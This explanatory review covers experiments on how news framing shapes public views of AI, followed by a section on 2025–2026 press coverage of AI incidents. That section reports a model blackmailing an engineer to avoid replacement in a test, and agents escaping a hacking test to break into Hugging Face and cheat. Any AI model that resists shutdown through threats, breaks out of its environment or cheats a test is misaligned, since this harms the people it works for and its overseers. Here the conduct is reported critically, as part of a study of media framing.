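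The catastrophe articles produced Bayes factors (BF₁₀) of 147,324 for an effect on social impact and 36.87 for an effect on safety testing. Humanlike wording produced no comparable evidence of an effect. When the researchers combined the packets on language models and recommenders, they found moderate evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with BF₀₁ between 3.8 and 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six, and for recommenders alone, it favored no effect on ten and was inconclusive on three.

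These figures depend on how large an effect the hypothesis predicts, because its fit to the data is judged against that prediction. Hou and colleagues assumed that the effects of humanlike wording would follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation (τ) of half a point on the five-point scales, so differences of up to half a point in either direction would be unsurprising.

The social impact question shows how the calculation works. Readers of both language-model packets moved 0.13 points in the favorable direction, so the difference between them was about zero. The published p-values imply that the uncertainty in that difference (its standard error, s) was about 0.073 points. If wording has no effect, a difference near zero is exactly what the experiment should find. If effects are typically around half a point, a difference near zero is possible but would be something of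 a coincidence. When the observed difference is zero, the Bayes factor is approximately

BF₀₁ = √(τ² + s²) / s = √(0.25 + 0.0053) / 0.073 ≈ 6.9

The researchers' exact calculation gave a Bayes factor of 6.64 in favor of no effect. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability of no effect at about 87 percent.

Half a point is a large effect to assume, because the three articles about catastrophe moved views of AI's effect on society by only 0.40. Under the rival hypothesis, changing the verbs would matter about as much as warning of disaster, so it is not surprising that the data counted against it. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with τ halved, the number of outcomes with moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommenders, and nearly all the others became inconclusive. No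 outcome shifted to showing evidence for an effect, so the researchers could fairly call the results consistent. But the experiment gives much better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

The researchers also tested whether readers start to use humanlike language, which could create a feedback loop between the press and its audience. Before and after the reading, participants described a picture of a person's conversation with a chatbot, and a language model counted the humanlike phrases. The researchers report "strong evidence" that the catastrophe articles increased these phrases, but the Bayes factor (BF₁₀) is 2.671. By their own convention that is inconclusive, and in the next paragraph they call a factor of 2.893 weak. The appendix tables cover only the 13 survey outcomes, so they can't be used to check the number. Unless it is a misprint, the experiment does not show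 that reading about catastrophe makes people write about AI as if it were human.

### How small an effect could go unnoticed

An experiment that finds no difference is informative only about differences it could have detected. Researchers usually ask how large a true difference would have to be for the experiment to find it four times out of five, which they call 80 percent power. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, that difference is about

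d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and d is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 percent.

Altogether, 366 people read a humanlike packet and 352 read a plain one, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations in how much each person's answers changed. For the language-model packets alone, with 175 and 162 readers, the smallest reliably detectable difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. For the social impact question, the published p-values imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or a little more for language models alone. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 points across both topics and about 0.2 points for language models.

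A difference of 0.13 points is equivalent to 13 readers in 100 moving one step along the scale, for example from "neutral" to "slightly negative", while the rest stay where they were. The experiment would probably have found an effect of that size, which is about a third of the effect of the catastrophe articles. It would almost certainly have missed a one-step move by only three or four readers in 100, though that share of a whole country could be millions of people. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter in a large population.

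The result for loss of control, the question closest to most public fears about AI, is less certain. Among readers of the language-model packets, belief in losing control fell by 0.12 points less with humanlike wording than with plain wording. The published p-value of 0.122 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.27. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with humanlike wording leaving this belief a quarter of a point higher than plain wording does, which would be substantial for a change of verbs. In the recommender packets, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction, which makes chance a more likely explanation.

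The experiment also measured opinions immediately after a single reading. Nearly 89 percent of the participants had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and all of them had presumably encountered humanlike language about AI for years. Seven pages of plain prose may not have undone that exposure in the group that read the plain version. Small effects could add up over repeated exposure, or the effect of that exposure could have worn off long ago. A single-session experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

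Another possibility is that humanlike language changes how much of a mind people attribute to AI without changing how dangerous they think it is. Hou and colleagues did not ask their readers about AI's mental abilities, but Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) did in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed 470 people either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that the models have capacities such as intentions and memory, and the result held in a second study with 604 people. The videos conveyed different ideas about what the models are, so this was not a test of wording alone, but it suggests that a short message can change beliefs about AI's mind. Both teams' results could be right if beliefs about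 AI's dangers depend on other things.

### Machine-like wording and trust

An experiment in Germany seems at first to contradict the finding that wording hardly matters. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 adults read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Versions of the article described the chatbot in humanlike terms (empathy and warmth), machine-like terms (precision and objectivity) or neither, and stressed either progress or risk. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

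Machine-like wording raised trust in the chatbot by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the version that used neither machine-like nor humanlike wording. Humanlike wording raised it by 0.28 points, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They attribute the gain from machine-like wording to a mental shortcut, the assumption that machines are systematic and accurate.

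These gains appeared only among people who read the version that stressed risk. In the version that stressed progress, the effect of machine-like wording on trust was 0.48 points smaller, or zero, and humanlike wording left trust about 0.12 points lower than no such description. Averaged over both versions, machine-like wording raised trust by about 0.24 points and humanlike wording by about 0.08. Silva Luna and colleagues had expected the descriptions to help most in the progress version. They suggest that the descriptions reassured readers whom the article had worried, and that readers of the progress version needed no reassurance.

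Results for humanlike and machine-like wording differed by 0.2 points in the risk version and by less in the other, a smaller gap than between either wording and no description. That difference may well be due to chance. The experiment also probably changed more than the wording, since precision and objectivity are claims about how well a medical chatbot performs.

Many participants may also have answered carelessly. Nearly three quarters gave the same answer to every question in more than one block of the survey, which often means that people are clicking through without reading. The registered plan would have excluded them all, but the researchers relaxed the rule before analyzing any data and excluded only the 47 worst cases. Careless answers can easily hide a difference between randomly chosen groups, though they are unlikely to create one.

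The German results also cast doubt on the idea that experience makes readers less susceptible to humanlike wording. People who used AI more, knew more about it and liked it better trusted the chatbot more, but the wording affected their trust about as much as other people's. Inie and colleagues likewise found that computer knowledge made no difference to whether people preferred humanlike descriptions. Neither study asked about blame, so Petersen and Almor could still be right about that, but their finding lacks support from the larger samples.

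A small Chinese study found the opposite preference among older viewers. Xu and Jiang (2025), in *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers’ attitudes*, recruited 37 people aged 55 or over and analyzed the answers of 32. Each person watched two one-minute news videos about hospital robots, one in humanlike language and one in machine-like language. The humanlike scripts called a device a "robot doctor" and described it as having a brain and eyes. Viewers felt more positive about the robots in the humanlike videos (17.97 against 17.16, p = 0.029).

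This result deserves little weight because the study had only 32 participants, too few for a precise estimate, and a single researcher read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers, which may have influenced the answers. The study also measured attitudes to physical robots, shown only in favorable videos, while the German study measured trust in a chatbot.

Age could explain part of the conflict. In the experiment by Inie and colleagues, people aged 61 to 65 were the only age group with a strong overall preference for humanlike descriptions. However, age made a significant difference in only one of the two rounds, and the researchers compared many age groups. Hou and colleagues had too few older participants to check, since only 57 of their 815 were over 60. The German sample would be better for this because about a third of participants were 60 or older, but the main analysis did not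 examine them separately.

Even changing the content of what people read about AI, not just the wording, can have little effect on their trust in it. In an Italian experiment, *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 people read one of three texts of similar length: a history of AI as a human achievement, a description of its technical abilities or, for comparison, a recipe for tiramisu. They then rated imaginary AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. People who read about AI trusted the systems no more and no less than those who read the recipe. The system's purpose made a much clearer difference. Participants trusted AI most in insurance and least in relationships, and they trusted systems that make recommendations more than systems that generate text or other content.

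### AI designed to seem human

Many studies that critics cite about humanlike AI are about design, and their results may not apply to journalism. Unlike newspaper readers, chatbot users see the chatbot's name and picture and exchange messages with it.

In the second experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, 868 people talked with a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. Half used "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm style, and half used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a factual style. People trusted the two about equally but felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale.

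In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,256 people who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly varied whether the chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was named "David" or given a code, and wrote like a person or like a machine. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

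In the randomized part of the experiment, humanlike features made the chatbot seem somewhat more human, mainly through its writing style, but had no significant direct effect on trust. Participants who found the chatbot more human also trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in its advice. The researchers conclude that humanlike AI lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, but the evidence for this comes from comparing participants with one another, not from the randomization.

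Overall, however, perceived risk was 0.084 points higher for each extra point on the seven-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed. That figure combines a reduction of 0.070 through trust in the chatbot's competence and an increase of 0.154 that this kind of trust does not explain. The reduction through trust was larger for people who knew little about finance, so humanlike design may reassure novices more than experts. But the participants differed in many ways besides how human the chatbot seemed to them, and Reani and colleagues warn that their analysis does not establish cause. The study also measured only the perceived risk of following one piece of investment advice, which a person could consider small while thinking AI a serious danger to society.

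## Experiments on stories of danger, progress and extinction

A story's content affects readers' opinions of AI much more than whether it uses humanlike verbs. Responses to the catastrophe articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* suggested this, and experiments with larger groups of readers found it too. Most of the evidence concerns how people rate AI's benefits and dangers. Support for regulation changes less, and researchers know very little about how long any of these effects last.

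### Two articles about the future of AI

A study published in *Science Communication* in 2025 compared hopeful and worrying news about AI. The researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults in May 2024, using an online panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. Some participants then read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, better public safety through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each student. Others read a 405-word article on the same subjects with the opposite slant, including students who never learn to write, harm done by unfeeling robots and growing surveillance.

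Participants answered on seven-point scales. The risks article lowered their ratings of AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points compared with the control group, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. Readers of the risks article were also less inclined to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks (by 0.67 points) and less willing to support its further development. The benefits article had weaker effects in the opposite direction.

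Views of governance changed less. The risks article increased the importance readers placed on federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, about a quarter of the change in their beliefs about AI's effects. It also increased agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI (by 0.31 points) and reduced general confidence in science (by 0.22). The benefits article had no detectable effect on any of these views, although the researchers had predicted that it would reduce support for regulation.

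Bad news had about twice the effect of good news on beliefs, and only bad news affected views of regulation. The experiment cannot show why, because each article contained several arguments, as the researchers acknowledge, and the difference could come from one vivid passage. The length of the text probably matters too. In an earlier American experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people read a single hopeful or fearful sentence, and support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful one, 55 percent after the fearful one and 58 percent with neither.

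The 2024 survey's comparison between its two articles is more reliable than its comparison of either article with the control group. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. That group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, they lost more than a third of the article readers, and those who remained were probably more patient than the control group. This problem would affect both articles in the same way, so it can't explain why their readers moved in opposite directions, with a gap of 1.20 points between them.

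### The distraction argument

The risks article dealt mostly with dangers close to everyday life. Some critics, notably Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, worry that stories about AI wiping out humanity push those dangers out of view. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar case, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention from more urgent problems. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which find it easier to discuss hypothetical future machines than the biased or intrusive products they already sell.

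The argument holds only if talk of extinction makes people or institutions pay more attention to distant dangers, and if this takes attention away from present harms instead of adding to the total attention AI receives. The lost attention must also have consequences, such as legislators writing fewer rules on discrimination or funders supporting less research on it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. It cites Grunewald (2023), who showed that policymakers and the public had not ignored current harms as interest in existential risk grew. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which one subject replaces the other. A weaker version could still be true, because attention to current harms might have grown even faster without the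 talk of extinction. No one can observe what would have happened, which is one reason to run experiments.

Other writers reject the idea that attention to extinction is wasted. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that van Erven criticized, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers believe existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial and argues that people should take a danger seriously on less evidence if the possible damage is very great. Neither reply settles whether discussion of extinction displaces other concerns, since someone could think the discussion worthwhile and still regret what it displaces.

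### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the argument holds for individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

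The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing similar. Each participant saw five headlines about existential threats, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated all three kinds of outcome. The main question in February asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this mixed up two things, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

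The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale, also used in June, the increase was 0.31 points. This was only about half as large relative to the scale, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

In February, people who had seen extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. The June increase was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after the correction. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, concern about present harms should have fallen. Alarming news about one danger may make people warier of the technology in general.

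The only hint that extinction headlines distract from present harms came in May, when people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Still, the May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and each rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas June participants rated all of them. A small effect in some circumstances remains possible.

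Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the question literally, since few people think biased software is as serious as human extinction. Their answers may reflect how uneasy each subject makes them more than how much damage they think it would do.

The design also let participants express concern about every danger. They rated each one separately, so they could be more concerned about extinction without being less concerned about discrimination. The distraction argument, however, is mostly about limits such as those on newspaper space and parliamentary time. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which comes closer to making them choose, but their published test of distraction uses the separate ratings.

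### What survives of the argument

Hearing about extinction probably does not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. Hoes cautiously said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, is also cautious. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions are distracted in what they put on their agendas, which experts they hear and what they fund. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

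Evidence about institutions is harder to get, because researchers cannot run randomized experiments on parliaments, and the existing evidence is mixed. Discussion of AI's existential risk has reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords has called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Legislators who give that warning have evidently not lost sight of present harms. There is also little sign that extinction has crowded out other subjects in the news, since Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in only about 7 percent of articles on AI's negative effects. Editors might still put those few articles on the front page, which a count of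 articles would miss.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to attract the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. This made participants choose between messages, which rating each one separately would not have done.

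Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychology to explain this, arguing that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

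The team works for advocacy and communications organizations that want to mobilize the public, so it had a practical reason to find out which messages fail. But participants only judged which messages were compelling. They did not report their opinions before and after, and the lowest-ranked message may still change minds. The ranking may also be a poor guide to whether people will act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

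### Alarm and trust in journalism

In a June 2023 test in the Netherlands, reporting on AI's dangers led readers to value reporters who check facts less, according to *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025). Journalists might expect the reverse, because readers who learn that anyone can now fabricate a convincing photograph may see more need for such reporters.

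Their 658 participants each read one short article designed to look like the Dutch news site Nu.nl. Five versions covered generative AI and disinformation: one was neutral, one stressed possible gains for society, one stressed possible losses, one was alarming and one was "relativizing". The relativizing version mentioned both threats and opportunities but played down the threats. A control group read about older workers in the labor market.

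Compared with the control group, people who read the alarmist article trusted journalism less, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and people who read about losses by 0.35. None of the articles made people significantly more likely to plan on using journalistic sources. The researchers had expected warnings to work by making readers unsure what was true, so they showed everyone four news pictures with captions, two real and two made with AI, and asked how certain they were about each. The articles did not change people's certainty. Dobber and colleagues suggest that readers became suspicious of information in general, including journalism.

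The alarmist tone may not have caused the drop in trust. The control article had nothing to do with AI, and the researchers found no further significant differences when they compared all the groups. So the alarmist article did not clearly reduce trust more than a neutral article about the same technology. With five articles and several outcomes, one or two modest results could also be due to chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that frightening AI news helps journalism, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

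### AI compared with other science

People may distrust an invention simply because it is new. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) compared trust in AI with trust in other scientific advances. In March and April 2024 they surveyed 1,491 members of a nationally representative panel of US adults. Participants read three paragraphs from science and news websites, one each on language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about AI in all three areas, and half read about other science. After each paragraph, they rated how much they trusted the advance.

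People trusted the AI advances less than the others in every area, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. The gap in medicine came almost entirely from women, who trusted the AI advance about a third of a standard deviation less than the other one, while men trusted the two about equally.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the paragraphs differed in more than AI. The medical paragraphs were a fair match, with one group reading about software that detects cervical cancer and the other about a possible drug for ovarian cancer. On relationships, one group read about chatbot companions such as Replika and the other about research on the brain chemistry of love. Trusting a chatbot companion means approving of something people might use, while accepting a finding about the brain does not. The gap was smallest where the match was closest,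 so part of the apparent distrust of AI in romance may be dislike of that product.

Nikolova and Angrisani also write that learning about AI advances "decreases trust", but everyone in the experiment read about some advance, so it can't show whether people trusted AI more or less than before. It shows only that, with similar amounts of information, Americans were less willing to trust the AI examples than the others.

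### The effects side by side

The last column of the table gives each change as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers, so that the main results can be compared where possible.

| Experiment | What people read | Compared with | Outcome | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science Communication* | Article on AI's risks | Definition only | Expected effect of AI on daily life | −0.80 | −13% |
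| *Science Communication* | Article on AI's benefits | Definition only | Expected effect of AI on daily life | +0.40 | +7% |
| *Science Communication* | Article on AI's risks | Definition only | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | +4% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June | Extinction headlines | No headlines | AI's capacity to cause catastrophe | +0.25 | +6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, May | Extinction headlines | No headlines | Impact of present harms | −0.42 (borderline) | −5% |
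| Hoes and Gilardi, June | Extinction headlines | No headlines | Impact of present harms | +0.11 (not significant) | +1% |
| Dobber and colleagues | Alarmist article on AI and disinformation | Article on older workers | Trust in journalism | −0.44 | −7% |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | AI advance in medicine | Other medical advance | Trust in the advance | −0.23 SD | – |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | AI companions | Research on love | Trust in the advance | −1.22 SD | – |

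Nikolova and Angrisani reported their results only in standard deviations (SD). Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of around one point, which would make their results roughly 6 and 30 percent of the scale. The gap over AI companions would then be by far the largest in the table, but in that case people rated what they had just read about. Broad opinions moved less, and support for regulation moved least.

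The small effect on regulation resembles the finding of Anand and colleagues that news stories changed readers' beliefs far more than their policy preferences. People may favor rules on AI for reasons unrelated to how frightened they are. Engagious, an American opinion-research firm, reports in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that respondents supported six policy measures, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If worry and support are that loosely connected, a story can raise worry considerably without adding much support for rules.

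*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, an experiment with parents, found a clearer effect on policy views. Parents who learned that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's mathematical skills changed their beliefs about the danger by 0.43 standard deviations. They became more supportive of collective restrictions, but their own demand for the tools hardly changed, possibly because a family that gives up AI alone could put its child at a disadvantage, whereas a rule applies to everyone. Warnings about a specific danger with an obvious remedy may change views on regulation more easily than general warnings about AI.

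### Reassuring and dismissive stories

Experiments have mostly tested alarming or hopeful stories about AI. No published experiment seems to have shown people a story that calls AI's dangers a hoax, an illusion or a marketing stunt and then measured whether they worried less. The closest test is Dobber and colleagues' relativizing article, which had no significant effect on trust in journalism, but the study did not measure how dangerous readers thought AI was. With about 112 people in each group, it could reliably detect only changes of around 0.45 points or more, about the size of the change the alarmist article produced.

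In the German experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, a version that stressed progress produced more trust in AI than one that stressed risk. But a reader can believe both that AI will cure diseases and that it may escape control, so stories about benefits can't substitute for stories that dismiss the danger, which dispute the second belief directly. Dismissive stories also give readers someone to blame, usually a company seeking publicity, so they might reduce fear of machines while increasing distrust of the people who make them.

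The missing experiments matter because readers seldom see only alarming stories. A dismissive story could cancel the effect of an earlier alarming one, reduce the fear only partly, or persuade only readers who already had doubts. No participant in the *Science Communication* experiment read both articles, so the stronger effect of the risks article is only weak evidence that reassurance would do little to counter alarm. The researchers called for tests with competing messages.

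Studies that try to persuade people that AI is dangerous show how much the audience matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, gave participants short readings on AI safety, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Afterward, the experts were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk among 89 people at a Harvard lecture rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, though the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The attendees had chosen to come, most already considered the danger serious, and there was no control group, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Dismissive stories may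 likewise work mainly on people who are already inclined to believe them.

### How long the effects last

None of the experiments on AI news described here included a follow-up survey days or weeks later, so the table shows only effects measured just after people finished reading. Nikolova and Angrisani call for studies that follow trust over time, but for now the only evidence on how long the effects last comes from research on other subjects.

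*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes older experiments that questioned people more than once, with widely varying results. Mutz and Reeves found that videos of uncivil political argument lowered trust in politics by 0.44 standard deviations compared with civil ones, but about a month later the difference was no longer significant. In an experiment by Tewksbury and colleagues, a news story favorable to regulating hog farms raised support for regulation by 24.1 percentage points compared with an unfavorable one. Three weeks later, the difference was 25.2 points.

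Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018) that opinion articles moved policy views by 10 to 20 percentage points and that the changes lasted at least a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later.

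People keep reading about AI, so repeated stories are the most realistic case. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who read either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 83 percent of the effect remained among people who read three messages and 32 percent among those who read one. The extra messages did not make the initial effect any larger, and after eight weeks only 6 to 8 percent of people in either group were still persuaded. If AI news works the same way, frequent stories about danger could keep concern high, but most of that concern would fade within a couple of months after the stories stopped. But climate change has been a settled political issue for decades, and people who are still forming a view of AI may keep new impressions for longer or lose them sooner.

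## Blackmail tests, rogue agents and the dispute over reporters' language, 2025 and 2026

Two of the best-known stories about dangerous AI in 2025 and 2026 began as reports that companies published about their own models. Anthropic described a test in which a model resorted to blackmail, and OpenAI described agents that got out of a test and broke into another company. Reporters took many of their most alarming words from the companies and often dropped the conditions attached to them. By September 2026 the OpenAI story had helped start a public quarrel among journalists, linguists and AI company staff about whether reporters should ever write that a machine wants something.

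### A blackmail test and its headlines

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. In one group of tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, doing so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values.

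The researchers had designed the scenario to bring out extreme behavior. They instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals and left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic reported that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The company concluded that its concerns about Claude Opus 4 did not amount to a major new risk.

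Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, covered the test for Fortune under a headline that ended "to avoid being shut down", which gives the model a motive. The headline names Anthropic but doesn't mention the test, so people who read only the headline could think the affair was real. The summary below it called the test fictional. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* mentions neither the company nor the test in its headline, and the present tense makes behaviour in one scenario sound habitual. The article named the company, described the test and explained that the model had only two options.

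The BBC quoted Anthropic's remark that extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit". That remark describes the model's conduct in general, so it is compatible with the 84 percent blackmail rate, which comes from one scenario that researchers had narrowed until blackmail was one of two possible outcomes. Readers who see only one of the two statements will misjudge how often the model resorts to blackmail.

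The motive language in these articles came partly from Anthropic, which reported the result under the heading "Opportunistic blackmail" and wrote of the model's "odds of survival". So a content analyst who counts motive framing in the coverage is partly counting the company's own wording.

Something similar had happened to an earlier test. In 2024 Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a worker online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, and had lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, calls this account "wildly misleading" and cites transcripts that show researchers guiding the model. The model did write the lie, but Harari left out how much help it had received first.

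A year after the blackmail test, Anthropic traced the behavior to fictional stories online, Leistner (2026) reported in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. The headline does not attribute a wish to the model, but it still moves responsibility away from Anthropic, which chose the model's training text. Early versions of the model had also claimed a variety of goals, some of them malicious, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that it thought published research transcripts about deceptive AI had influenced some of these claims. If Anthropic is right, stories about scheming machines can affect how the machines behave as well as affecting the public.

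### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) has the plainest headline of those that followed. It names the company and the breach and gives the model no motive. It also omits the test, and "caused by" could equally describe a faulty software update or an attack.

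*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but the word does not appear in the company's July 21 statement. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test, went to "extreme lengths" and looked for information they could use to "cheat". These words also describe the models in human terms, but they describe excessive devotion to a task, while "rogue" suggests that the models had abandoned it.

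The next day, in the *Scientific American* article *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) questioned the word "rogue". The article quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who said "It's not gone rogue" and thought the agent had cheated to do what the testers asked. Yet the title the magazine supplied to search engines was "What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack".

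Toohey's (2026) short Boing Boing article is headlined "To ace a hacking test, AI broke out and hacked a real company". The 13-word headline covers the test, the escape and the damage but doesn't name OpenAI, which appears in the article's first sentence.

OpenAI used stronger language in August, in a fuller account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called the incident a "warning shot" and referred to dangerous actions that "no human directed". Fortune (2026) had already called the incident a warning shot on July 22, when it also referred to a "plot of its own creation" and asked whether the incident would finally bring regulation. Companies evidently pick up alarming phrases from the press, as the press does from companies.

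OpenAI also reported that the agents sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". The next day, TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reported that the agents had organized into a swarm that "did whatever it took to achieve its goal". Kevin Roose's chatbot began to describe a shadow self after Roose raised the idea, whereas these agents used "swarm" among themselves. Their use of the word is therefore better evidence about how they worked together, but it is poor evidence of an alien mind, because programmers had long used "swarm" for groups of cooperating programs and the models had learned from programmers' writing.

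Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a column from October 2026, has the most dismissive headline of the group. The column refers to a "rash of safety failures" at AI companies, but people who read only the headline could think the summer's stories were false. A researcher who classified the column by its headline would therefore misclassify it.

| Headline | Framing | Test setting | Company | Damage |
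|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan: model threatened to reveal affair "to avoid being shut down" | Motive | Left out | Named | Sounds real, though the engineer was invented |
| BBC: "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" | Motive | Left out | Left out | Sounds real, though the engineer was invented |
| Fatimah: "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" | Motive and alien | Left out | Named | Included |
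| Toohey: "To ace a hacking test, AI broke out and hacked a real company" | Motive | Included | Left out | Included |
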